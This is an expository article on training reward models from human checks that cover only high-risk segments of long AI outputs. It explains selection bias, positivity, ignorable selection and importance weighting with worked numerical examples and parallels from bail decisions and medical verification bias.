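# Training on human feedback that covers only high-risk output segments

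## How human checks of selected segments become training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their output. People judge samples of a system's writing, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the system then learns to write text that the second model scores highly. A person can easily read all of a summary or chat reply, but a research report of several thousand words is harder to judge in full, and people who check such long outputs often read only the parts that an automatic score marks as likely to be wrong. Developers who have paid for these judgments can reuse them as training data, but the data then come from an unrepresentative sample, because they cover only the parts that looked bad. What a model learns from such a sample, and whether statistical weights can correct for how it was selected, are questions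 for both survey statistics and machine learning.

### Why people check long outputs in parts

Annotators check only selected segments because checking every claim is expensive. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators verified every claim in 170 chatbot answers to factual questions. Each claim cost about $7.50 and took about nine minutes of work, counting all three annotators. Answers contained 11.3 claims on average, so checking a typical one cost roughly $85 and took an hour and forty minutes of work.

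Deep research reports, which AI agents write after searching the literature, are much harder to check. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepFact* that a single report can contain hundreds of checkable statements, and that one hard statement can take an expert hours. In their pilot, annotators concentrated well on the first several claims but did worse as the report went on. The team therefore had PhD-level specialists check a sample of about 40 sentences per report, and the whole effort still took more than 400 expert-hours.

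When AI writes faster, people still need just as long to review its work. In *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional work products from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that each comparison of finished work took an expert over an hour. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that an expert takes 404 minutes to do one of the benchmark's public tasks and 109 minutes to review it, so a workflow in which someone reviews every output can be at most about 3.7 times faster, even if the AI writes instantly. Managers also can't budget review time by page count, because a short answer may rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be quick to assess (*Managing Verification Debt*, 2026).

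When people check a report in parts, developers also learn where it is wrong, not just that it contains an error. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested the value of this on competition mathematics. They trained some models to recognise correct solutions using a label for each step, and others using one label per solution, with identical solutions for both. The models trained on step labels picked correct solutions more often at every dataset size the researchers tried.

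A *segment* is a part of a long output that a person checks as a unit, such as a claim, a paragraph or a reasoning step. Niwa and colleagues used a language model to split answers into atomic claims, each with a single proposition. Huang and colleagues kept sentences whole, because splitting introduces errors, and counted a sentence as contradicted if any claim in it was. The same text will usually have a higher error rate when measured by sentence than by claim, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the segments are.

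### How a risk score decides what people see

A *risk score* is an estimate, computed before any human review, of how likely a segment is to be wrong or harmful. *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang et al., 2026) computes one by sampling 20 further responses to each prompt. The score for each claim in the original response is the share of further responses that contradict it, counting only those that take a position on it. Sampling 20 responses takes a lot of compute, so *SpanUQ* also trains a small add-on network to predict the score from the language model's internal activations in a single pass.

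Five outside annotators checked 2,000 segments against references such as Wikipedia and academic publications to test whether the resampling score tracks real errors. They judged 5.8% of the segments scoring below 0.2 to be wrong, and the rate rose through every band of the score, to 87.6% at 0.8 or above. So the score sorts segments well. But the lowest band held 1,562 of the 2,000 segments, so it contained about 90 of the roughly 370 errors in the whole sample. This means that about a quarter of the errors had low-risk scores. Some of these are confident mistakes, which score low because the model repeats the same false claim in every response.

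Developers turn scores into a reading list in various ways, and the differences matter later. What they fix, knowingly or not, is each segment's *selection probability*, the chance that it goes to a human checker. With a fixed budget, the simplest rule ranks everything by risk and sends the top of the list to reviewers. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, study this rule for whole answers; an answer above the cutoff gets a review for certain and an answer below it gets none. (They argue that risk alone is a poor guide even for catching errors, since some high-risk answers are hard to repair, and that the ranking should also count how fixable and how serious an error would be.)

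Pinterest uses a less strict version for posts rather than AI-written text. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which human reviewers by default see every item whose score reaches a threshold, and auditors check a sample of the items below it. Huang and colleagues sampled sentences without a risk cutoff. They set quotas by how central a sentence was to its report, then drew sentences at random within each quota, giving extra weight to those that an automatic fact-checker had tagged as unsupported.

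The threshold is the simplest case to reason about. A *flagged segment* is one whose risk score is above the threshold for human checking.

### From verdicts to a reward model and a policy

An AI system, called the *policy*, writes a long output. Software cuts the output into segments and gives each one a risk score. Human checkers read the segments flagged as high-risk, and perhaps a few others, and mark each one correct or incorrect. Developers use these marks to train a *reward model*, which learns from human judgments how to score outputs. They then use the reward model's scores to select further outputs or to train the policy to write outputs that score higher.

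A reward model that scores each step of an output separately is a *process reward model*. The usual way to train one treats every step as its own small classification problem, according to *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), and the loss is cross-entropy. Let $x_i$ be a segment together with the text before it, let $y_i$ be 1 if the checker marked it correct and 0 if not, and let $p_\theta(x_i)$ be the probability of "correct" that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. Over $n$ labelled segments the loss is

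$$L_{\text{CE}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,y_i \log p_\theta(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p_\theta(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for a given segment. If the model gives a segment a 90% chance of being correct and the checker agrees, the segment adds about 0.1 to the sum. If the checker marks it incorrect, it adds about 2.3. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average. An unchecked segment has no $y_i$ and does not appear in the formula.

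*SPARE* (2025) applies this loss, up to a constant factor, to the steps of worked solutions. Once one step in a mathematical solution is wrong, it is unclear what it would mean for a later step to be right, so *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines the label as the position of the first wrong step. In a report, whether one claim is correct usually doesn't depend on the others, so each claim can have its own label.

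The second common loss needs pairs of responses rather than single verdicts. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that each response has a hidden score and that the probability of preferring one over the other depends only on the difference between their scores. For prompt $s_j$, preferred response $a_j^{w}$ and rejected response $a_j^{l}$, with $r_\theta$ the score that the reward model gives, the loss over $m$ pairs is

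$$L_{\text{BT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(s_j,a_j^{w}) - r_\theta(s_j,a_j^{l})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A one-point lead in score corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a two-point lead to an 88% chance. Adding ten points to both scores does not change these probabilities. A model trained this way can rank responses to a prompt, but its scores have no natural zero and cannot be read as error rates. By contrast, $p_\theta$ in the cross-entropy loss is meant to be a probability.

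Verdicts on segments can also be used with this second loss. *SPARE* builds pairs for training the policy directly, in which the preferred solution has the right final answer and a larger share of steps marked correct. The marks come from a machine judge, an AI model that labels segments in place of a human. When a checker corrects a flagged claim, the corrected response and the original also form a pair, with the corrected one preferred, and the two differ only where something was flagged for checking.

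Developers can use the scores to select solutions or to train the policy. Lightman and colleagues used them only for selection. They generated many solutions to each problem, multiplied the step probabilities in each solution into one score, and kept the highest-scoring solution. A ten-step solution whose steps each get 95% scores about 60%, so the probability the model gives each step affects the result, even for kinds of steps that labellers rarely saw. Training the policy with reinforcement learning is more common. In the standard form, which Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers train the policy to raise its average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as.

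*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used human judgments at scale to train 15 generations of models for the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. To build them, Meta sampled conversations, had annotators compare responses, trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the comparisons, and trained the next chat model against those reward models. Apart from some deliberate adjustments, Meta aimed to show annotators conversations in proportion to user traffic. This was meant to keep the training data close to the *target distribution*, the mix of cases on which the trained model is meant to do well. When the goal is a policy that writes good long outputs, the target distribution is all the segments the system produces, because the reward model will have to score all of them. Selecting segments by risk score deliberately moves the labelled data away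 from that mix.

### Two uses of the same labels

Organisations usually pay for checks of risky segments to catch errors before readers do. The labels from these checks have two other uses, which are easy to confuse.

One use of human checks is to estimate the error rate, such as the share of all segments the system wrote this month that are wrong. This is a single number, an average over the target distribution. The other use is to train a model that has to return a sensible score for any segment, including segments nobody has checked.

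Pinterest uses its reviewers' and auditors' verdicts both to estimate how many bad items slip through and to retrain its model. Gao and colleagues write that "the model changes what gets observed", so they record whether each label came from review or audit and how likely the audit was. For the estimate, they give each label an importance weight, which corrects for its having been selected too often or too rarely. For retraining, they instead assemble batches of past items and limit how far each batch may depart from the natural mix.

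An importance weight can multiply each term of either loss, just as it does in an average. But the weight is justified as a way to estimate an average, and training a reward model is a different problem. The rest of this section depends on whether a weighting that corrects the estimated error rate also corrects the trained model.

### A running example

Suppose a system has written 10,000 segments. The risk score flags 1,000 of them, and 30% of these are wrong, which makes 300 errors. Only 2% of the 9,000 unflagged segments are wrong, but that adds 180 errors, for a total of 480 and a true error rate of 4.8%. The flagged segments are 15 times as likely to be wrong as the others. The ratio between the top and bottom bands in Zhang and colleagues' data is the same, though both rates are lower here.

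The budget covers 500 checks. At the prices Niwa and colleagues paid, these cost $3,750 and take 75 hours, while checking every segment would cost $75,000 and take 1,500 hours. The *flagged-only design* spends all 500 checks on flagged segments. The *450/50 design* spends 450 on flagged segments and 50 on unflagged ones. Both designs choose segments at random within each group.

| Design | Flagged segments checked | Unflagged segments checked | Errors found, on average | Errors as a share of checks |
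|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged-only | 500 of 1,000 | 0 of 9,000 | 150 | 30% |
| 450/50 | 450 of 1,000 | 50 of 9,000 | 135 + 1 = 136 | 27.2% |

Under the flagged-only design, each flagged segment has a 50% chance of being checked and unflagged segments have no chance. Under the 450/50 design, each flagged segment has a 45% chance and each unflagged segment has a 1 in 180 chance. The 50 checks of unflagged segments turn up one error on average, so a manager who counts errors caught will see those checks as nearly wasted.

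The example assumes that checkers are always right, so any distortion in it comes from the selection alone. Real checkers make mistakes. The specialists whom Huang and colleagues recruited, working in their own fields without AI help, correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims.

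## What selecting by risk changes in the labels

Even checkers who never made a mistake would produce distorted training data if they read only risky segments. Let $x$ be what the reward model sees, usually a segment and the text before it. Let $y$ be the checker's verdict, and let $S=1$ mean that somebody checked the segment. The labelled data then follow the distribution

$$P(x,y\mid S=1)=P(x\mid S=1)\,P(y\mid x,S=1).$$

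Selection can change the mix of inputs, $P(x\mid S=1)$, so that some kinds of segment are more common among the labeled segments than among all segments. It can leave a region of inputs with no labels. It can also change the relation between input and label, $P(y\mid x,S=1)$, so that the same text is wrong more often among checked segments than among all segments.

### A changed mix and a missing region

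Under the 450/50 design, flagged segments make up 90% of the labels but only 10% of the output. As a result, 27.2% of the checked segments are wrong, against 4.8% of all segments. This is easy to correct for when estimating an error rate, because the manager knows the size of each group. The error rate is 30% among the 1,000 flagged segments and 2% among the 9,000 others, so the weighted average is 4.8%.

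Arithmetic can't do the same for a region with no labels. Under the flagged-only design, the checks point to about 300 errors among the flagged segments and give no information about the other 9,000. Any number of those could be wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 93%. If the manager assumes that unflagged segments are no worse than flagged ones, the upper end falls to 30%, but the manager can't confirm that assumption from the labels.

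Leaving a region unlabeled can also make a trained model's predictions there much less accurate. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies lenders who see repayment only for applicants whose score reaches a threshold. In one of its examples, there are two groups of people, all of whom would repay. The model has a single parameter, so it can raise its prediction for one group only by lowering it for the other. When everyone is labeled, the best model within the parameter's allowed range gives both groups a 50% chance of repaying. When only the accepted 10% are labeled, training pushes the parameter to its upper limit. If that limit is 5, the model gives the rejected 90% a 0.7% chance of repaying.

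*Positivity* is the condition that checkers have some chance of seeing every kind of segment in the target distribution, or $P(S=1\mid x)>0$ for every $x$ that occurs there. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this rarely holds when experts' decisions determine which labels exist, because the cases that experts find easy to rule out never get a label. Sometimes the missing labels are impossible to get. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of scans for the spread of oesophageal cancer, where doctors can take tissue only from the spots that light up and so cannot check a clean scan this way. Similarly, when labelling stops at the first wrong step of a solution, the later steps get no labels.

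### When the relation between text and verdict survives

Picking segments because they are likely to be wrong does not by itself change how often a given text is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y\mid x,S=1)=\frac{P(S=1\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)}{P(S=1\mid x)}.$$

Suppose that the chance of a check depends only on $x$, perhaps with a random draw on top. Once $x$ is known, the verdict then has no further bearing on whether anyone checks the segment, so $P(S=1\mid x,y)=P(S=1\mid x)$. The two terms cancel, leaving

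$$P(y\mid x,S=1)=P(y\mid x).$$

This is called *ignorable selection* because it depends only on information the trained model also receives as input. The cancellation also requires positivity, $P(S=1\mid x)>0$, because otherwise the fraction is zero over zero.

A risk score can therefore predict errors very well without changing the relation, as long as software computes the score from text that the reward model also reads. In the running example, 30% of the checked flagged segments are wrong on average, the same share as among all flagged segments.

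The resampling score of Zhang and colleagues is a borderline case. It depends on 20 further responses that the reward model isn't given, but once the prompt and the claim are fixed, which responses the language model generates is random and unrelated to whether the claim is true. So in theory, selection by this score is ignorable for a reward model that is given the prompt. In practice, the reward model would have to infer from the text how often the language model contradicts itself, and whatever it can't infer acts like hidden information.

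### How hidden information changes the relation

Developers have good reasons to build risk scores from more than the text. Software may search for sources that contradict a claim, or count user complaints. It may also check the whole document and find that page nine contradicts page two, while the reward model scores page two without access to later pages. A reward model given only the report would also lack the fact-checker's tags that Huang and colleagues used to choose sentences.

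In odds form, Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid x,S=1)}{P(\text{right}\mid x,S=1)}=\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid x)}{P(\text{right}\mid x)}\times\frac{P(S=1\mid x,\text{wrong})}{P(S=1\mid x,\text{right})}.$$

The last factor is 1 when selection is ignorable. It grows when selection depends on evidence unavailable to the reward model, and this makes incorrect segments more likely to be checked than correct ones that the model can't distinguish from them.

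Suppose the reward model in the running example can detect only whether a claim contains an exact figure. An exact figure raises a claim's risk score somewhat, and a search that finds a contradicting source raises it a lot. A claim without a figure (a "plain claim") reaches the threshold only if a source contradicts it. The totals below come from the running example.

| Kind of claim | All segments | Wrong | Flagged | Flagged and wrong | Error rate, all | Error rate, flagged |
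|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an exact figure | 2,000 | 240 | 800 | 160 | 12% | 20% |
| Plain | 8,000 | 240 | 200 | 140 | 3% | 70% |
| Total | 10,000 | 480 | 1,000 | 300 | 4.8% | 30% |

Across all segments, claims with figures are four times as likely to be wrong as plain claims, but among the flagged segments, plain claims are three and a half times as likely to be wrong as claims with figures. The score flags 58% of the wrong plain claims and only 0.8% of the right ones, so the odds that a plain claim is wrong are about 75 times higher among flagged segments than overall.

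Weights based only on the text make the estimated error rate less accurate here. The flagged-only design checks about 400 of the 2,000 claims with figures and 100 of the 8,000 plain ones, so a developer who knows only the text would weight each label by 5 for claims with figures and by 80 for plain ones. Those weights restore the mix of claims, but the error rates among the checked claims stay at 20% for those with figures and 70% for plain ones. The estimated overall error rate rises from 30% to 60%, while the true rate is 4.8%.

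### The same problem in courts and clinics

Courts face this problem with bail, because they learn whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases the defendant. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this the *selective labels problem*, because the labels exist only where an earlier human decision allowed them to. The judge also sees things in the courtroom that no case file records, and these may affect both the decision and the outcome. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that many methods for selectively labelled data assume that no such hidden factors exist.

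Lakkaraju and colleagues got around part of this problem by using differences in how often judges release defendants. The records of lenient judges include outcomes for people whom strict judges would have jailed. A developer could do something similar if the threshold for human checking had been lower in some months than in others. Developers also have an advantage over courts, because software usually picks the segments and can record exactly what information it used to pick them.

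Medical researchers described the same problem earlier and called it *verification bias*. Many patients get a cheap test, and mainly those who test positive get the definitive one. Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Scans look abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. If only biopsied patients are counted, the scan detects 91% of cancers (50 of 55) and is normal in 58% of patients without cancer (35 of 60).

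Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It assumes that the biopsied patients in each group are typical of that group, and scales their results up to the whole group. That gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones. The scan actually detects only 57% of cancers, and it gives a normal result for 91% of healthy patients.

A test's predictive value is the share of patients with a given result who have the disease. It is unbiased if doctors choose whom to verify by the test result alone. de Groot and colleagues add that it becomes biased once other information about the patient influences the choice. The first case is another example of ignorable selection, with the test result in place of $x$.

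The same happens in the running example. Among the checks in the 450/50 design, the risk score appears to catch 135 of 136 errors (99%), but it actually flags 300 of 480 (62.5%). The corrected figure depends on very few cases. If the 50 unflagged checks turn up no errors, which happens about 36% of the time, the corrected share is 100%; if they turn up two, it is about 45%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in their example, where changing the diagnosis of one patient with a normal scan from cancer to healthy can raise the corrected share of cancers caught from 77% to 87%.

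### Heart attacks that the model could not see

In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) give the clearest recent demonstration of a changed relation. They studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to find patients with dangerously reduced blood flow to the heart. Confirming the diagnosis requires threading a catheter into the heart's arteries. Doctors choose whom to test based on the ECG and on symptoms and blood results that the models aren't given.

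The researchers trained three models on emergency patients who had the catheter test, to predict which of them would receive a stent or a bypass within ten days. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. The three models reached 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients.

Untested patients have no catheter result, so the researchers instead counted their major cardiac events, including deaths, in the next 30 days. For these patients, AUROC fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, meaning the models tended to give higher scores to those who did better.

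Some heart disease leaves the ECG looking normal. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets the catheter test only if something else looks alarming, and such patients often have disease. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore go with high risk, as plain claims do in the table above. Most people with normal ECGs never have the test, and the pattern doesn't hold for them.

The team then trained a separate model for each form of the disease on a Chinese dataset in which every patient had undergone the test, and applied the models to the untested American patients. Models for three kinds of heart attack, which tend to show on the ECG, still had an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.709. A model for unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUROC of 0.310. Of the tenth of patients with the lowest scores from this model, 34.3% had a cardiac event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the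 tenth with the highest scores.

Some of this drop may come from changing the outcome rather than the patients. The angina model scored only 0.402 on 30-day events even among patients who had the test. The patient data therefore support the mechanism but don't separate its effect from that of the changed outcome.

A simulation isolates it, because there the researchers knew the truth about everyone. They set 70% of disease cases to be undetectable from the model's input and gave most of those cases a second clinical sign, hidden from the model, that prompted testing. The ranking reversed only when undetectable cases and selective testing were both present. The team then trained the same kind of model in several ways and evaluated each version on untested cases:

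| Training on tested cases | AUROC among the untested |
|---|---|
| No weights | 0.378 |
| Weights from the model's own input | 0.378 |
| Weights from the true testing probabilities | 0.638 |
| No weights, detectable disease only as the label | 0.638 |

Weights built from the model's input made no difference. They are the same for every case with the same input, so they can't change the share of those cases that are positive, and the model was flexible enough to fit each range of inputs separately. The true, or "oracle", probabilities also depended on the hidden sign, so weights based on them counted patients tested because of that sign less heavily. With these weights the model's ranking recovered, even though the model still received only its usual input.

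### Feedback that users volunteer

When users choose whether to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down at all, the selection probabilities are unknown. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to estimate a chatbot's average quality from such clicks. One approach they tested groups conversations by topic and assumes that, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond. This assumption, called ignorable selection given the topic, fails if dissatisfied users click more often.

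If that assumption fails, true quality can't be determined from the clicks alone. Each topic has two observed quantities, the number of responses and the share that are positive, but three unknowns: the true quality, and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Suppose 1,000 conversations receive 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. Those counts would result if 80% of the conversations were good and 5% of satisfied and 30% of dissatisfied users responded, but also if 40% were good and 10% of each group responded.

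The proposed solution is to use outside knowledge about how people click. The best model starts by assuming that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, but it lets both figures vary by topic. The test used simulated clicks on about 10,000 chatbot responses that GPT-4 had already graded, 62.5% of them good. The table gives the error of each estimate in percentage points. The first column is the largest possible ratio of dissatisfied users' response rate to satisfied users' response rate within a topic.

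| Largest response ratio | Plain average of clicks | Inverse-probability weights by topic | Model with beliefs about response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

When selection is ignorable within topics (the top row), weighting is almost exact and the extra beliefs make the estimate worse. In the other rows, weighting removes only about a third of the error, and the model with beliefs does much better, coming within 4 to 13 points of the true value. That result is probably optimistic, because the simulated response rates for satisfied users ranged from 2% to 12% and averaged 7%, exactly where the beliefs were centred. A company with wrong beliefs about its users would get a worse answer. Even with good beliefs the uncertainty was large, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72% in the row with a ratio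 of 10.

This work yields only an average, but training a reward model requires a label for each response. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on simulated user actions such as copying an answer. A copy shows that the user liked the answer, but a missing copy may mean either dislike or inaction. Their simplest baseline treated every uncopied answer as disliked. Adding standard inverse-probability weights corrected for who acts but left liked but uncopied answers labeled as disliked. Across three datasets, the share of variation in true preferences that the model explained fell from 12% to 6%, stayed at 15%, and rose from 55% to 59%. Their own method, which estimates both how likely the user is to have liked each answer and how likely the user is to act, raised these shares to 31%, 52% and 79%.

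### Which condition each design breaks

The corrections in the coming sections assume positivity and ignorable selection. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows why these assumptions matter when evaluating decision algorithms. If the human decision-maker may have seen more than the algorithm does, the data generally determine only a range of possible results. To get a single answer, the paper assumes ignorable selection and a strict form of positivity, in which the selection probability stays above some fixed level.

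A developer can verify positivity by reading the selection rule. It is harder to verify that selection is ignorable because, as de Groot and colleagues note, data that lack the hidden information can't show whether it influenced the selection.

The flagged-only design breaks positivity, since unflagged segments have no chance of being checked. If the risk score uses only text that the reward model sees, selection is still ignorable and the labels are accurate for the flagged region. If the score also uses a source search, selection is no longer ignorable, and the gap in coverage becomes hard to spot because the labels include both claims with figures and plain claims, the only kinds the reward model can tell apart. The labels still include none of the 7,800 plain claims that the score left unflagged.

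The 450/50 design satisfies positivity, although an unflagged segment has only a 1 in 180 chance of selection. It also satisfies ignorable selection if the risk score is based on the text, but not if it uses a source search. In that case the developer can still correct for the selection by weighting the labels, as the oracle weights did in the heart simulation, because the developer set the selection probabilities. Weighting each flagged label by 1/0.45 and each unflagged label by 180 brings the expected error rates back to 12% for claims with figures and 3% for plain claims, even though the reward model never sees the flag. The developer has to store the selection probability with each label, as Pinterest does for its audits, because nobody can work it out from the text afterwards.

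## What a reward model learns from the selected labels without correction

A developer can ignore the selection probabilities and train the reward model directly on the checkers' labels with cross-entropy loss. What the model learns then depends mainly on whether it can distinguish flagged segments from unflagged ones. It also depends on whether the developer omits unchecked segments or fills in labels for them.

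### A base rate that is too high

Suppose the reward model cannot tell flagged segments from unflagged ones, perhaps because the risk score uses a source search that the model has no access to. If it also finds nothing else in the text that predicts errors, the best it can do is give every segment the same probability $p$ of being correct. With $k$ "correct" labels out of $n$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\big[\,k\log p+(n-k)\log(1-p)\,\big],$$

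which is lowest at $p=k/n$. The 450/50 design produces 364 "correct" labels out of 500 on average. So the model learns that 27.2% of segments are wrong, when the true figure is 4.8%.

Reward models usually compute a score in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a segment is wrong, and then convert it to a probability. On this scale, the true error rate is −2.99 and the learned rate is −0.98. This difference of about 2.0 means the model overestimates the odds of an error by a factor of about 7.4.

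A model that can tell some segments apart may still have the same shift in all its scores. The shift doesn't change the order of the segments, but it changes which ones fall above a fixed cut-off. A segment with a 12% chance of being wrong gets a predicted chance of about 50%, so a developer who rejects everything above 50% would reject segments that are right 88% of the time.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, give an example of an over-strict reward model. They trained it on 40,000 steps of formal logic and proofs, half of them wrong, with labels from proof-checking software. One solution to an inequality problem rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step, which did not affect the answer. The model scored that step 1.00 before training and 0.68 after. They suggest that formal labels made the model too strict. The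 high share of errors in the training data could have had the same effect, and one example isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Extrapolating to segments nobody checked

A model that can recognise flagged segments from their text does better under the 450/50 design. Without weighting the labels, it can learn a 30% error rate for flagged segments and, on average, a 2% rate for unflagged ones, because having fewer labels in one group doesn't change the error rate within it. But the 2% figure rests on only 50 labels. If they include no errors, the model would learn that unflagged segments are never wrong. About 26% of the time they include two or more errors, and the learned rate is then at least double the true 2%.

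The flagged-only design provides no labels for unflagged segments, so the model has to extrapolate to them. Suppose half the flagged segments have a risk score near 0.9 and are wrong 40% of the time, while the other half have a score near 0.7 and are wrong 20% of the time. A logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the log-odds, then predicts a 2.1% error rate at a score of 0.2. That happens to be close to the true rate for unflagged segments. If the two halves were wrong 33% and 27% of the time, the average would still be 30%, but the regression would predict 15% at a score of 0.2.

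Even in the lucky case, with 250 checks in each half, sampling error gives the prediction a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 7%. The labels also can't show whether the line stays straight below the threshold.

Large neural networks aren't linear, so we have to measure how well they extrapolate. The evidence from mathematics is mixed. Lightman and colleagues tested a reward model trained on step-by-step labels on more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. Choosing the solution the model scored highest out of 100 gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

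Reward models tend to be worse at finding errors in harder problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models to find the first wrong step in 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, or to report that there was none. A model they trained on PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset of human step labels, scored 68.2 on grade-school problems and 44.3 on the hardest set. Another reward model fell from 70.8 to 21.0. Some of this drop would happen without any extrapolation, because errors in hard problems are harder to spot. GPT-4o, which Zheng and colleagues only prompted to criticise each solution, also fell, from 79.2 to 53.5.

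Kamoi and colleagues tested the same PRM800K-trained model outside mathematics. On three reasoning puzzles, such as sorting words, the solutions it picked were right 67.1% of the time on average, compared with 69.7% for those picked by a general model with no reward training. It also did worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another (56.4% against 58.4%), but better on a broad exam with the mathematics removed (62.0% against 58.0%). The two models started from different versions of the Qwen language model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, but the results don't show that it helped consistently on unfamiliar tasks.

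None of these tests trains a reward model on risky segments and evaluates it on routine ones, which is the test a developer with flagged-only data needs. Routine text may well be easier to judge than Olympiad problems, but it carries a different risk, that the model will mark errors where there are none.

### How small errors multiply

When developers multiply segment scores to score a whole output, overestimating each segment's error rate by a few percentage points can make the final score much too low. For example, if a report has 40 unflagged segments, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong, it has a $0.98^{40}=0.45$ chance of being free of errors. A model that has learned a 5% error rate would estimate that chance as $0.95^{40}=0.13$.

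This can also change which report the model ranks higher. Compare the 40-segment report with a short one that has eight unflagged segments and two flagged ones. The short report's true chance of being free of errors is $0.98^{8}\times0.7^{2}=0.42$, slightly lower than the long report's. A model that has learned the correct error rate for flagged segments but a 5% rate for unflagged ones gives the short report 0.33 and the long one 0.13, so it wrongly ranks the short report much higher.

 

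Lightman and colleagues noticed that multiplying step scores creates a slight bias against longer solutions. This hardly affected their results. Choosing solutions by the product of the scores solved 78.2% of problems, and choosing by the lowest score solved 77.6%. But candidate solutions to one mathematics problem probably differ less in length than research reports do. Using the lowest score avoids the compounding, but it ignores every segment except the worst.

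### Entering unchecked segments as correct

Some developers may prefer a label for every segment, and the easiest way to get one is to label a segment correct unless a checker marked it wrong. Under the flagged-only design, checkers find 150 of the 480 errors on average. The other 330 enter the training data as correct, including all 180 in unflagged segments.

The table shows the error rate that a model would learn on average in each case. The last column is for a model that can't tell the two groups apart.

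| Training data | Flagged | Unflagged | Groups not told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 30% | 2% | 4.8% |
| Flagged-only, unchecked left out | 30% | no labels | 30% |
| 450/50, unchecked left out | 30% | 2% | 27.2% |
| Flagged-only, unchecked entered as correct | 15% | 0% | 1.5% |
| 450/50, unchecked entered as correct | 13.5% | 0.01% | 1.4% |

Leaving out unchecked segments causes a reward model to overestimate how often segments contain errors if it can't separate flagged from unflagged segments. Entering the unchecked segments as correct causes that model to underestimate it, and also harms a model that can separate the two groups. The 50 checks of unflagged segments no longer help much, because the one error they are expected to find is outnumbered by 8,999 "correct" labels.

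Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove a result that suggests excessive trust is the worse problem when developers use a reward model to pick outputs. Suppose the reward model only approves or rejects, and a developer generates many responses and keeps one that it approves. Let $p$ be the share of responses that are good and $\alpha$ the share of bad responses that the model approves. If it approves every good response, then as the number of responses grows, the chance that the kept one is good approaches

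$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

For reports made of 40 unflagged segments, $p$ is 0.45. A model that has learned that unflagged segments are never wrong approves all of these reports, so $\alpha=1$, the limit is also 0.45, and generating more reports doesn't help. If the model rejects every bad report and only some good ones, the limit is 1, and the developer only has to generate more reports. But the theorem is only about whether the kept report is good, so a model that rejects most long reports could still do well by this measure by keeping short ones.

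### What a pairwise loss cancels

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so a base rate that is too high cancels if it shifts both scores equally. It doesn't cancel if one response has more flagged text than the other and the shift differs between flagged and unflagged text.

Extrapolation errors cancel only where the two responses share the same unflagged text. When a checker corrects one flagged claim and the corrected report is paired with the original, the rest of the text is identical, so the pair provides little information about how to score unflagged segments. The resulting errors appear later, when the model compares two reports with different unflagged text.

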